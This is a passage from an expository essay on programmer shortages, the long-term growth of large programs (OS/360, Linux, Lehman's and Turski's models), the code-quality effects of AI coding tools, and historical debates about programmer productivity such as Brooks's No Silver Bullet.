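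The figure of 55 million is still an upper limit, since many people open a spreadsheet only to read it or type in data. *End User Software Engineering* compares it with fewer than 3 million professional programmers. Even if only one in ten of the 55 million wrote formulas or queries, they would outnumber the professionals by nearly two to one. They mostly wrote small programs to get some other job done, so they did not replace the people who built banking systems or compilers. But they did produce many small reports and calculations that would otherwise have waited in the data-processing department's queue or never been requested.

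### How a small difference in growth becomes a large shortage

The shortage forecasts were persuasive because growth compounds. Suppose, purely for illustration, that demand for software grows by 12 per cent a year, while the number of programmers and the output of each programmer both grow by 4 per cent. Demand and capacity start out equal. After ten years:

demand = 1.12^10 ≈ 3.1 times the starting level

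capacity = 1.04^10 × 1.04^10 ≈ 2.2 times the starting level

Demand then exceeds capacity by about 42 per cent, which leaves about 29 per cent of the wanted work undone. If the same rates continued for thirty years, demand would be nearly three times capacity. Someone who believed the three growth rates would reasonably conclude that the industry would fall further and further behind demand.

The result is very sensitive to those rates, though. In Beckhusen's figures, the computing workforce grew from 781,000 in 1980 to 1.5 million in 1990, or nearly 7 per cent a year. Using that rate instead of 4 per cent cuts excess demand after ten years from 42 per cent to about 9 per cent. The gap disappears if productivity also grows by 5 per cent a year instead of 4, and nobody in the 1980s could measure programmers' productivity growth to within one percentage point.

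The number of people with the title "programmer" grew by only about 4 per cent a year between 1980 and 1994, on counts that are not quite comparable, so an assumption of 4 per cent would have been about right for them. The wider workforce grew faster because of systems analysts, engineers and other computing staff. Whether that growth closed the gap depends on how much of the software work those people did, which cannot be determined from their job titles.

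The example is also based on the assumption that only hired programmers can meet the demand for software. A company that bought a packaged program, or whose accountants built their own spreadsheets, got some of the software it wanted without anyone hiring another programmer.

### The shortage of 1997

The Commerce Department's 1997 report used the same kind of arithmetic, presenting the gap between projected demand and the number of new graduates as evidence of a shortage. Government projections implied that the country would need an average of 95,000 new programmers, systems analysts, and computer scientists and engineers a year between 1994 and 2005, but only 24,553 students earned bachelor's degrees in computer and information sciences in 1994.

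GAO examined the argument in March 1998 and found "serious analytical and methodological weaknesses". The comparison left out 15,187 computing degrees and certificates below the bachelor's level, graduates in other subjects, and workers who retrained. These omissions mattered because in 1993 only about a quarter of people in computing jobs had a computing degree. The rest had studied subjects such as business, engineering, psychology or economics.

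That fraction reverses the argument. If computing graduates also made up a quarter of new recruits, 24,553 graduates would imply about 98,000 recruits in all, slightly more than the 95,000 required. This estimate is rough, since not every graduate takes a computing job and the share of graduates may have been higher among new recruits than among older workers. But the department's two numbers were about what one would expect if the industry kept hiring as it always had.

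The report's evidence on vacancies came from a trade association, the Information Technology Association of America, which estimated that 190,000 computing jobs were unfilled. Only 271 of the 2,000 companies in its sample had replied. GAO considered this 14 per cent response rate far too low for a national estimate, and noted that the association had not asked how long posts had been empty or whether the pay offered was enough to attract anyone. The association's second survey had a response rate of 36 per cent and produced an estimate of 346,000 vacancies.

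A large number of vacancies does not prove a shortage. The National Research Council's *Building a Workforce for the Information Economy* (2001) explains that when people change jobs often and posts take a long time to fill, there will be many vacancies even if supply equals demand. If a fifth of staff leave each year, close to the rate in a 1997 salary survey, and each replacement takes three months to find, one post in twenty is empty at any moment. The association put core computing jobs at about 3.35 million in a table reproduced by the National Academies, so its 346,000 vacancies were about one in ten. On these assumptions, ordinary turnover would explain roughly half of them.

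GAO concluded only that the report had failed to show a shortage, not that none existed. The Commerce Department replied that it had never said there was a shortage and had merely explored the possibility. GAO answered that readers could reasonably take the title, which referred to "the shortage", as a claim that one existed.

### Software that nobody wrote

Employment statistics count only the programmers that companies managed to hire. If a company wants ten programmers and can hire only six, the statistics show six, and they don't record the project it cancels or never proposes as a result. The tenfold growth in computing jobs therefore shows that the supply of people was not fixed, but a shortage could still have lasted the whole time. Employment might have grown twentyfold if employers could have found enough people.

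Pay is better evidence on this point, because a worsening shortage should push programmers' earnings up faster than those of other professionals. GAO found that from 1983 to 1997, weekly earnings in computing occupations rose about as fast as in all professional specialties, while those of systems analysts rose slightly more slowly. Some salaries jumped in 1996 and 1997, which suggests a tight market in those years. The longer comparison is evidence against a shortage that kept getting worse, but not against a steady one. It also doesn't cover the late 1960s, when *Fortune* reported that salaries were rising rapidly.

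### Fewer jobs for the young

By 2025 the worry was that there were too few jobs for programmers, rather than too few programmers. Software developers had an unemployment rate of 3.3 per cent that year, lower than the 4.3 per cent for all workers but higher than the 2.5 per cent for managers and professionals as a group. Difficulty finding work is concentrated among people starting out. The bureau still expects developer jobs to grow by 10 per cent between 2025 and 2035, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations.

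Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used ADP payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, and software development is among the exposed ones. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall had been 15 per cent a year earlier.

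Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Companies had mostly cut back on hiring young people rather than dismissing them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to assist them. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain.

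Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the difference between occupations predates ChatGPT, and the pattern is stronger in ADP's data than in national surveys. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, which weakens the popular alternative explanation that interest rates caused it. It also persists when they leave out computing occupations and technology companies, so it is evidence about office work in general, not only about programmers.

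Poor job prospects may put students off computing. The number of bachelor's degrees in the subject has fallen before, by more than 40 per cent between 1986 and 1994, and the Commerce Department later cited that fall as a reason to expect a shortage. Employers coped in the 1990s by hiring people with other degrees. Another fall would do companies little harm if AI takes over the work of junior developers. Otherwise, they would be short of junior developers and, a few years later, of experienced ones.

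## Measurements of how large programs grow

Testing the claim that complexity limits the size of programs requires measuring the same program over many years. Growth in the workforce is not enough to refute the claim. If complexity halts growth, new versions should add less and less, and eventually nothing.

### OS/360, release by release

The first measurements of how large programs grow came from IBM's OS/360, the operating system discussed at Garmisch. In *A model of large program development*, Belady and Lehman (1976) analysed 21 sets of observations covering almost a decade of releases. They measured the system's size in modules, the separate pieces of code that made it up, and counted how many modules programmers added or altered for each release.

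The system grew by about 200 modules per release, though the number varied. Releases came further and further apart, so growth per day slowed. Programmers handled about 11 modules a day throughout, despite better languages and tools and changes in staffing, but each release required them to handle a larger share of the system. On the fitted curves, the fifth release had about 1,760 modules, of which they handled 17 per cent, or 27 days' work at 11 modules a day. The twentieth had about 4,760 modules, of which they handled 62 per cent, or 268 days' work. These figures show how adding the same 200 modules could come to take ten times as much work, though they are not the actual intervals between releases, since releases overlapped.

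Belady and Lehman also found a practical limit of about 400 new modules per release. Three releases stood out for approaching or exceeding it. After one of them, IBM had to issue an unplanned clean-up release. The other two were late and performed disappointingly. After the last of the three, release 20, the system split into at least two independent systems. In later data on 26 releases, size fluctuates erratically from that point on.

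Belady and Lehman fitted a logarithmic curve to the program's size over time. Such a curve rises ever more slowly but never reaches a ceiling, and they wrote that it suggests "unlimited growth potential, though at a decreasing rate". Programmers could always add another module, but it would take them longer unless they first restructured the system. Belady and Lehman also warned that 21 data points from one system needed extreme care, although a second, smaller operating system from the same organisation showed similar trends.

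### Lehman's laws

Belady and Lehman turned these patterns into three "laws" of software evolution, and Lehman later extended the list to eight. The laws apply to programs that people use for a real-world purpose, not to, say, a program that solves a fixed mathematical problem. In *Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution* (1997), Lehman, Ramil and colleagues checked the laws against a financial transaction system made by the British company Logica and running at about a hundred sites.

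| Law | First stated | Claim | Logica evidence, as Lehman and colleagues judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1974 | People must keep adapting a system or it becomes less satisfactory | Supports |
| 2 | 1974 | Complexity increases unless someone works to contain it | Supports |
| 3 | 1974 | Growth regulates itself around a smooth trend | Unclear |
| 4 | 1980 | The average rate of work stays constant over a system's life | Supports |
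| 5 | 1980 | Average growth per release stays constant, because people must stay familiar with the system | Unclear |
| 6 | 1980 | Functions must keep growing to satisfy users | Supports |
| 7 | 1996 | Quality seems to decline unless people rigorously maintain the system | No data |
| 8 | 1996 | Development is a feedback system with many loops | Supports |

The second law matters most for a complexity ceiling, but it is almost impossible to refute. Israeli and Feitelson point out in *The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution* that both rising and falling complexity fit the law, because a fall may be the result of work done to reduce complexity. Testing the law requires a numerical prediction.

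### Turski's inverse-square model

Władysław Turski, one of Lehman's co-authors, supplied one:

S(next) = S + E/S²

S is the number of modules in the current release, and E is a constant representing the effort that goes into each release. *Evolution and Growth in Large Libre Software Projects* (Robles, Amor and colleagues, 2005) gives the usual reason for squaring S. A system of n modules has up to n(n − 1) possible connections between them, which is 9,900 for 100 modules and 39,800 for 200. If programmers have to consider all of them, a system twice as large is about four times as hard to extend, so the same effort adds about a quarter as much.

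It follows that size grows roughly as the cube root of time. If a release adds d modules, and d is small compared with S, the cube of the size rises by about 3S²d. The model sets d equal to E/S², so the cube rises by about 3E with every release, whatever the size. After t releases from a starting size S₀:

S³ ≈ S₀³ + 3Et

Once the starting size is negligible, S ≈ (3Et)^(1/3). *The reference model for smooth growth of software systems revisited* (Turski, 2002) later restated the model as a differential equation, in which size changes continuously.

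If a system has 1,000 modules and E is 100 million, the next release adds 100 modules, the one after that adds 83, and the third adds 71. At 2,000 modules a release adds only 25, and at 4,000 it adds about 6. The system takes about 23 releases to reach 2,000 modules and another 187 to reach 4,000, because each doubling takes eight times as many releases as the one before.

In Turski's model, total effort grows with the cube of a program's length. This is more pessimistic than the assumption Dijkstra disputed in 1972, that effort grows with the square of the length. Turski's model still has no maximum size, but extending the program eventually becomes so slow that a manager might well call it a ceiling.

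Lehman and colleagues estimated E in Turski's model from only the first six Logica releases. The model's sizes for all 21 releases were then wrong by about 75 modules on average, less than 3 per cent of the final size. But a straight line fitted the full data about equally well. They preferred Turski's curve partly because "No system can grow forever", which assumes the point at issue.

The end of the Logica series also counts against the model. The system grew from 977 to 2,315 modules between the first and nineteenth releases. Under the model, this implies an E of about 210 million and an increase of about 40 modules in the next release. The actual increase was 381, the largest in the series. The six major new versions added 367, 205, 65, 185, 145 and 381 modules, with no obvious decline.

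### Linux

The Linux kernel, the central part of a free operating system, was a much harder test. Godfrey and Tu, in *Evolution in Open Source Software*, examined 96 versions released up to January 2000. Linux was already large, and hundreds of loosely coordinated people worked on it, many of them volunteers, so they expected growth to slow down. It had sped up instead. Leaving out comments and blank lines, the size of the development versions followed this curve almost exactly:

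lines = 0.21 × days² + 252 × days + 90,055

On this curve, which counts days from the release of version 1.0 in March 1994, Linux was growing by 252 lines a day at first and by more than 1,100 a day at the start of 2000.

Turski's model assumes constant effort, and the number of people working on Linux was rising, so faster growth alone does not refute it. But the curve gives a seventeenfold increase in size and a 4.5-fold increase in daily growth over those six years, so for the model to hold, the effort E would have had to increase by a factor of 17² × 4.5, or about 1,300. Lehman preferred to count modules, but even the roughly tenfold rise in the number of source files implies at least a hundredfold increase in effort. Linux already had a community of developers at version 1.0, and in January 2000 its credits listed just over 300 significant contributors. The workforce can hardly have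 grown a hundredfold, so adding to Linux did not get harder at anything like the rate in the model.

Robles and colleagues measured every release of Linux up to December 2004, when it had 4.1 million lines, and found slightly stronger acceleration than Godfrey and Tu had. Israeli and Feitelson extended the record to August 2008, covering 810 versions. They found that growth became closer to linear after 2003, but saw no evidence that complexity was slowing it. Other researchers disagree about the shape of the growth curve, and one pair concluded that growth had been linear all along, which is still much faster than cube-root growth.

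### Why modular programs can keep growing

Godfrey and Tu's explanation was that Linux is less of a single program than its size suggests. More than 60 per cent of the code was device drivers, which let the kernel operate particular hardware, such as a network card. A driver has to work with the kernel but rarely with other drivers, so someone can write one without understanding the rest. This undermines the reason for the square in Turski's model. A thousand modules that may all affect each other have 999,000 possible connections. If they form 50 independent groups of 20, there are only 19,000 within the groups, plus whatever links each group to the core.

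The explanation also accounts for the acceleration. Suppose one new group of drivers appears each year and every group grows by 10,000 lines a year. After five years there are 150,000 lines, and after ten years 550,000, although no group has grown any faster. Robles and colleagues looked for this pattern and largely found it, with most groups of drivers growing linearly while the number of groups kept rising.

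Some of their other results fit less well. Several parts of Linux outside the drivers also grew faster than linearly, including the networking code and the small core that manages memory. The kernels of FreeBSD, NetBSD and OpenBSD, free operating systems descended from Berkeley's version of Unix, also include drivers, yet these kernels grew roughly linearly or more slowly over the whole period. So independent parts permit rapid growth but do not guarantee it, because people still have to write and accept them. Godfrey and Tu noted that FreeBSD's developers checked outside contributions more carefully and supported fewer devices, while Linux took in large pieces of finished code from companies such as IBM. Where a program's structure keeps complexity under control, the supply of contributors and the time to review their work can become the limit instead.

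### Larger samples and the programs they leave out

Linux may be unusual, since Robles and colleagues also measured 18 other large free programs and found that 16 grew linearly or nearly so. Hatton, Spinellis and van Genuchten (2016), in *The Long-Term Growth Rate of Evolving Software*, assembled a far larger collection, 404 million lines of mostly open-source code. The median project grew by 21 per cent a year, which doubles its size in about three and a half years. Among projects of less than a million lines, larger ones did not grow more slowly. Under Turski's model, a program could keep growing by 21 per cent a year only if the effort going into it rose by 77 per cent a year (1.21³ = 1.77).

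Growth rates varied widely around the median. A quarter of the projects grew by less than 8 per cent a year and another quarter by more than 47 per cent. Many projects were also small. Hatton and colleagues state a minimum of 50,000 lines, but their summary of project sizes gives a median of about 20,000. The median project history covered four and a half years. Results for such projects provide little evidence about what happens at ten million lines.

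The way these studies chose projects is a bigger problem. Hatton and colleagues started with 7,465 projects and dropped 5,346. Most of those were empty, but they also excluded 555 with less than a year of history and 339 whose size changed too erratically. They wanted projects with continual change and generally increasing functionality. That is reasonable for estimating how fast a healthy project grows, but poor for testing whether complexity stops projects from growing, because a project that stalled was less likely to qualify. Robles and colleagues likewise chose mature programs with active communities.

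Both studies are therefore likely to understate how often complexity stops a program from growing, because they mostly cover programs that survived. Programs that failed before release because they became too complex left no public code to measure, and companies rarely publish the history of abandoned products. There are some signs of what the studies miss. Godfrey and Tu mention that the maintainers of the programming language Perl had begun a massive redesign because its core had become almost unmaintainable. Hatton and colleagues describe a company whose product's growth slowed from 25 per cent a year to 6 per cent after ten years, as its main engineers spent more and more time fixing problems.

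A single surviving program can refute a forecast size limit, even if the sample excludes programs that failed. Hatton and colleagues cite figures for American military aircraft in which the F-4A carried 1,000 lines of software in 1960 and the F-35 carried 5.7 million about fifty years later. These figures show that teams learned to build much larger programs, but not that one program can grow indefinitely, because the two aircraft run different programs. They also do not show what fraction of attempts at that size fail.

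### What a line of code measures

Lines of code are easy to count, and a count is good evidence of whether a program of a given size can exist, but worse evidence of how much the program does or how hard it is to understand. Linux developers often start a new driver by copying an old one, and they keep drivers for obsolete hardware in case someone still needs them. Some of the longest driver files contain mostly data. When Godfrey and Tu measured Linux, any working copy used only 15 to 50 per cent of the source files.

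Other measures can show a different pattern of growth. Israeli and Feitelson counted system calls, the requests that other programs can make of the kernel, and found that their growth slowed after 2003 while the line count kept climbing. They also measured branching, the number of places where a function (a named block of code) can take different paths. The median function's score fell from 4 in 1994 to 2 from 2003 onwards. The average fell mainly because developers added many small functions, so the difficult old ones may not have become any simpler.

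Line counts are an even worse measure of productivity. A programmer who replaces 1,000 tangled lines with 300 clear ones has made the program smaller and better. Adding lines now takes very little effort. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) report in *Debt Behind the AI Boom* that Claude added nearly 500,000 lines to an experimental compiler within a few weeks.

### Repositories with AI-written code

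If AI makes code easy to write, complexity should become a problem sooner, unless AI also makes the code easy to maintain. Researchers have begun to look for this effect in public repositories, which store a project's code with a record of every change. The best evidence comes from comparing projects that adopted an AI tool with similar projects that did not, before and after adoption.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) applied this method to Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. Adopting Cursor raised the number of lines added by 29 per cent on average, but the gain was significant only in the first two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30 per cent and code complexity by 42 per cent, and both stayed high. Duplication did not change significantly. The short burst of growth followed by a slowdown resembles the pattern seen with the OS/360 releases that exceeded 400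 modules, though developers may simply have lost their initial enthusiasm for the tool.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) made a similar comparison for coding agents, which carry out whole tasks with less supervision. It separated projects that had already used AI in their editors from those that had not.

| Average change after adopting an agent | No earlier AI editor | Earlier AI editor |
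|---|---|---|
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | +36% | +3%, not significant |
| Lines added | +77% | −6%, not significant |
| Density of duplicated lines | +8%, not significant | −1%, not significant |
| Code complexity | +35% | +43% |

Complexity rose in both groups even after the analysis adjusted for code size. The projects with earlier AI use became more complex without a measurable increase in output. Neither study supports the common worry that AI fills projects with duplicated code.

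Liu and colleagues looked for defects in 302,600 commits that AI tools had openly signed, in 6,299 repositories, by running automatic checkers on the code before and after each commit. About 9 per cent of the commits introduced at least one problem. Nine tenths of the problems were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but do not necessarily break it. AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. Of the problems the researchers could trace, 23 per cent were still in the latest version of the code.

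These numbers are hard to interpret because people also leave unused variables behind, and Liu and colleagues did not run the same checks on human commits. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compared code that was probably AI-generated with matched human code. The commits involving AI were smaller and more localised but needed more follow-up changes, which is consistent with AI moving some of the work from writing code to maintaining it.

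The extra maintenance may not be inevitable. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) linked configuration files that guide the AI within a repository to smaller declines in quality after projects adopted coding agents. Well-run projects may be more likely to write such files, so the files themselves may not be the cause. AI's removal of code smells is also an example of the work that can offset rising complexity under Lehman's second law. If AI can do enough of that work well, faster growth need not end in a slowdown.

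The studies cannot yet settle this. They mostly cover tools from 2024 to early 2026, which newer models have surpassed, and *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) notes that research has focused on short-term measures. AI-signed commits became common only in mid-2025, and Belady and Lehman needed almost a decade of releases to see how much OS/360's development had slowed.

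## Productivity data on languages, tools and reuse

The growth of programs and of the workforce does not show how much labour a given piece of software takes. Toolmakers promised to reduce that labour, and the boldest promised to make programmers unnecessary. Brooks noted in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that people had been expecting "automatic programming" for almost 40 years. The term meant generating a program from a statement of the problem. Brooks quoted the computer scientist David Parnas, who called it a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers had at the time.

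### Gains credited to each generation of tools

When they were new, Fortran and COBOL met Parnas's definition of automatic programming. These high-level languages let people write a formula or a payroll rule in readable notation instead of machine instructions. Brooks reported that most observers credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity, but he cited no measurement.

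Structured programming came next. It restricts programs to a few simple patterns that a reader can follow. Dijkstra recommended a similar approach in 1972, when he thought programmers might soon build the same systems with a few per cent of the labour, a gain of twentyfold or more. Brooks (1995) reports in *"No Silver Bullet" Refined* that the consultant Capers Jones later believed the gain was threefold. Jones compared equivalent COBOL programs written ten years apart, one with structured methods and one without. Other things also improved over those ten years, so structured programming may not account for the whole gain.

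With a fourth-generation language, a user describes a report or a data-entry screen and the system produces the program. Brooks explained that such generators work well for jobs like sorting because a few parameters describe the problem, and there are known methods of solving it and explicit rules for choosing between them. He thought most software lacked these properties, but a lot of office software may have them. InfoQ's *No Silver Bullet Summary* (2008) reports that Dave Thomas, who had worked on programming tools at IBM, said on a panel that most business systems do little more than store and update records. Thomas thought that people using a fourth-generation language on a mainframe would already have finished building these systems. If so, companies had given up part of an earlier productivity gain by moving to newer technology.

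Computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools were programs for drawing up designs, checking them and generating code and documents. Ed Yourdon, who had predicted mass unemployment among American programmers, told Brooks he saw people getting a fivefold improvement from workstations and software tools. Tom DeMarco, who also wrote about software projects, had not seen any organisation improve tenfold in ten years, whatever combination of methods it used. Jones, Yourdon and DeMarco had all seen many projects, but they gave their impressions without describing any controlled comparison.

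### Experiments on programmers

Researchers did run a controlled experiment on time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer from their own terminals. Without it, programmers submitted their work in batches and waited for the results. In 1966 the System Development Corporation asked twelve experienced programmers to write and debug two programs, one that evaluated algebraic expressions and one that found the way through a maze. Each person debugged one program at a terminal and the other under a simulated batch system with a two-hour wait for every run.

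The experiment became famous for a different result, a 28-to-1 difference in debugging time. One programmer needed 170 hours to debug the algebra program and another needed 6. Sackman, Erikson and Grant published this result in a widely read 1968 summary that left out the raw data. A speaker at Garmisch mentioned the figures, and they spread from there into the trade press and textbooks. People used them to argue that differences between programmers matter far more than differences between tools.

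The 28 to 1 ratio does not support that argument. Dickey (1981), in *Programmer Variability*, reexamined the raw data and found that the slowest programmer had worked in machine language with the two-hour wait, while the fastest had used a high-level language at a terminal. The ratio therefore includes the effects of both the language and terminal access. After adjusting for these, and for earlier experience of time-sharing, Dickey attributed a range of only 5 to 1 to the programmers themselves. Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, made fewer adjustments. Separating the batch and terminal groups reduced the ratio to 14 to 1, and leaving out the people who used machine language reduced it to 9.5 to 1.

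Lampson (1967) criticised the experimenters for not considering what their numbers meant. But their data can be used to estimate how much time-sharing helped. Dickey found that, among the eight programmers who already knew the high-level language, debugging was 2.5 times as fast at a terminal as in batch, mainly because of the two-hour waits in batch. If debugging takes half the time on a project, Amdahl's law implies that the whole project would go about 1.4 times as fast.

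Comparing the best and worst of twelve people is a poor way to estimate typical differences, so Prechelt collected work times from 61 experimental tasks with 614 participants. The slowest quarter typically took two to three times as long as the fastest quarter. The slower half usually took less than twice as long as the faster half, except on programming tasks, where the gap was often wider. Most participants were students working on small tasks, but a 1984 field study of 166 professionals found a similar ratio of 1.9 between the halves.

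Even these smaller differences make tools hard to test. In Prechelt's data, the standard deviation of work times within a group was about half the average time, and groups had about 11 members. Suppose an experimenter gives a tool to one group of 11 and withholds it from another. The uncertainty in the difference between their average times, as a fraction of the average, is about

0.5 × √(1/11 + 1/11) ≈ 0.21

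By the usual statistical standard, the groups would have to differ by more than 40 per cent before the experimenter could rule out chance. An experiment of this size would usually fail to detect a 20 per cent saving in time, even though that would be worth a great deal to a large company.

Prechelt's later comparison of seven programming languages had the same problem. Third Bit's *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) looks only at the participants who used Java, about 30 per cent of the total. Their times ranged from 3.8 to 63 hours, and the 75th-percentile time was 2.55 times the 25th-percentile time. With that much variation within one language, only a large difference between languages would stand out.

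### Cost models and the Knowledge-Based Software Assistant

Databases of completed projects cover much larger jobs than any experiment. Barry Boehm, who drew the 1973 cost curve, used one to build a cost model called COCOMO, whose second version his team calibrated on 161 projects. Its estimates came within 30 per cent of the actual effort 71 per cent of the time. Boehm, Brown and Bose (1999), in *KBSA Life Cycle Evaluation*, give the 1998 version:

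effort in person-months = 2.94 × M × size^B

Size is in thousands of lines of code. M is the product of seventeen ratings for factors such as staff ability, required reliability and tool use. B determines how quickly effort rises with size. For a 100,000-line missile program built with average 1990s practice, M was 1.21 and B was 1.076, which gives about 505 person-months.

The exponent bears on the complexity ceiling because it determines how fast effort grows with program size. With B at 1.076, a program twice as long takes 2.1 times the effort. It would take four times the effort under the square law that Dijkstra disputed, and eight times in Turski's model. The database probably understates the effect of size a little, since it contains completed projects from organisations that were good enough to keep thorough records. But that bias would have to be very large to hide a square law.

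Tools have a modest effect in the model. It multiplies effort by 1.17 for a project with very poor tools and by 0.78 for one with very good tools, so the best-equipped projects need about two thirds of the effort of the worst-equipped. This is a much smaller gain than Yourdon's fivefold improvement. Both figures could be right, because the model compares projects from roughly the same period, while Yourdon included the benefit of new workstations.

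Boehm and colleagues built their forecast around this model to judge an early attempt at AI programming. A 1983 report had proposed a Knowledge-Based Software Assistant, and the US Air Force's research laboratory supported work on it. Developers would write a formal specification, and the assistant would generate the program from it. To change the program later, they would edit the specification and regenerate the code. The assistant would also use stored expert knowledge to help manage the project.

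By the late 1990s Andersen Consulting had built a prototype of the whole system. Boehm and colleagues found that it was hard to scale to large projects, that it offered too few tools, and that commercial products had overtaken much of it. They concluded that it would not appreciably help critical defence projects. The wider programme had some useful by-products, including program generators for parts of avionics and military message processing. These succeeded in narrow fields, as fourth-generation languages had.

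Boehm and colleagues still thought the ideas were promising and used COCOMO to estimate what a well-funded version could achieve. Commercial technology and ordinary improvements in defence practice alone would cut the effort for the missile program from 505 person-months in 1998 to about 66 in 2013. Adding the assistant would cut it to about 22. That is a 23-fold gain over 1998 practice, but only a threefold gain over what developers would have had in 2013 without the assistant. Boehm and colleagues complained that most studies of new technology make only the first comparison.

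The forecast depends mostly on how much code people would still have to write. In the commercial case, the overall gain is 7.7-fold. A factor of about 4.2 comes from cutting the program from 100,000 lines to an effective 30,000, mainly through reuse and generated code, and a factor of 1.8 comes from better ratings (4.2 × 1.8 ≈ 7.7). Better ratings for tools contribute only 7 per cent. Boehm and Brown chose the size reductions by judgement and discussed them with two industry experts. The model converts their opinion about future reuse into person-months, so its accuracy on past projects is little evidence that the opinion was right.

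Boehm and colleagues compared their result with earlier forecasts and with a trend that Bernstein published in 1997. Bernstein tracked the number of machine instructions that each line of source code produces, and found that it rose tenfold every 20 years between 1960 and 1995. These figures are easier to compare as annual rates.

| Figure | Gain | Period | Gain per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
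| Jones, structured COBOL | 3× | 10 years | 12% | Expert's impression |
| Bernstein, instructions per line | 10× | 20 years | 12% | Trend from 1960 to 1995 |
| Defense Department programme, 1983 | 4.3× | 10 years | 16% | Forecast |
| Defense Department strategy, 1991 | 4× (12× possible) | 15 years | 10% | Forecast |
| Boehm and colleagues, commercial technology | 7.7× | 15 years | 15% | Forecast |

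A productivity gain of 12 per cent a year would have matched the growth in demand in the earlier illustration of a shortage, so the same number of programmers could have kept up. But Bernstein's measure probably overstates the gain, because a line that calls a large library routine can bring in thousands of instructions, of which the program may need only a few.

### Brooks's argument

Brooks argued in 1986 that no single development in technology or management would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within ten years. None of the figures above comes close to that.

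Brooks began by distinguishing essential from accidental difficulty. The essential part is designing the concepts that make up the program: its data, its algorithms and how they fit together. The accidental part, by which he meant incidental, is expressing that design in a programming language and making it run within the machine's limits. Fixing errors belongs to both parts, since errors can be in the design or in its expression.

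He then claimed that tools such as better languages and faster computers reduce only the accidental part. If that part makes up a share *a* of the work, Amdahl's law limits the gain from even a perfect tool to

1 / (1 − a)

A fivefold gain therefore requires at least 80 per cent of the work to be accidental, and a tenfold gain at least 90 per cent. Brooks believed that the share had already fallen well below that, partly because high-level languages had removed so much accidental work. His argument is consistent with large gains in the past. If high-level languages made programmers five times as productive, at least 80 per cent of the earlier work must have been accidental.

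The arithmetic shows only that a tool for the accidental part could not give a tenfold gain. To explain why the essential part would stay hard, Brooks named four properties of software. It is complex for its size, because programmers merge similar parts, so the ones that remain are all different. It has to conform to rules and other systems that people designed without any common principle. Its users keep wanting changes. And no single diagram can capture it, because data flow, the order of events and the dependencies between parts form different patterns.

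Brooks applied the argument to the proposed solutions of his day. With a computer ten times as fast, programmers would still spend most of their time thinking. A mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification, but getting the specification right is the hardest part of the job. He wrote of AI that the hard thing about building software is "deciding what to say, not saying it". He largely used "AI" to mean expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists, and he expected them to help mainly by giving inexperienced programmers the knowledge of the best ones.

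Brooks thought that a sustained effort to develop and spread many innovations together should yield a tenfold improvement. In 1995 he judged that this forecast had been, if anything, too optimistic.

### Cox, Harel and Brooks's later review

Cox (1990), in *There Is a Silver Bullet*, replied that the remedy was a market in which specialists sold standard components for other people to assemble. Cox argued that programmers built almost everything from scratch, whereas nobody building a house would order plumbing made entirely of unique parts. Cox compared the change to gunmakers' move from hand-fitted muskets to interchangeable parts. The paper predicted that the programmer shortage would eventually disappear, as the shortage of telephone operators had, by "making every computer user a programmer".

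Cox had a commercial stake in the idea because he had co-founded a company, Stepstone, to sell such components. He said the company had proved the concept with a wide range of customers, but acknowledged that components were hard to make general enough, hard to document and expensive to adapt to each new computer, and that programmers preferred to write their own. He was still comparing programming to musket making before interchangeable parts when Gibbs's article *Software's Chronic Crisis* quoted him in 1994.

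Brooks agreed enthusiastically that reuse addresses the essential part of the work. A buyer who uses someone else's component avoids designing it as well as coding it. The limit of 1/(1 − a) applies to tools that help people express a design, not to cases where people can avoid making the design.

In *Biting the silver bullet*, Harel (1992) agreed with most of Brooks's specific points but was much more optimistic. According to Brooks, Harel objected to the sharp division between essence and accident, to judging each tool in isolation, and to a ten-year limit too short for significant progress. Harel also imagined someone publishing the same argument in 1952. Programs of one or two hundred lines were as daunting then as large systems were in 1992, and methods for writing them improved about tenfold over the next 25 years.

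Brooks answered that the argument would have failed in 1952 because accidental difficulties took up most of the work then. He also disputed the history, pointing out that about eight programmers had written a complex program for processing the American census in 1952, and that General Electric was running a payroll program of more than 80,000 words by 1956. He said of the time limit that people selling new methods promised quick results, and that a tenfold gain over 40 years would be "hardly magical". A gain of that size needs only 6 per cent a year, so he and Harel disagreed less about the long run than the titles of their papers imply.

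Harel's thought experiment still shows that accidental difficulty is easier to identify in hindsight. Brooks could say that it dominated in 1952 because later tools had removed it. Someone writing in 1952 would have found it harder to tell which difficulties a future tool could remove, and the same was true in 1986. Brooks admitted that his 1995 estimate of the accidental share, "about half or less", was only an opinion. He said that measurement could in principle settle the question, and pointed out that none of his critics had claimed a share as high as nine tenths.

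Other correspondents questioned whether all the essential complexity was necessary. Lars Sodahl, a management consultant, told Brooks that most of the complexity in his projects came from badly run organisations, so a program that reproduced it only preserved the organisation's problems. If he was right, simplifying the organisation would reduce the work more than any programming tool would.

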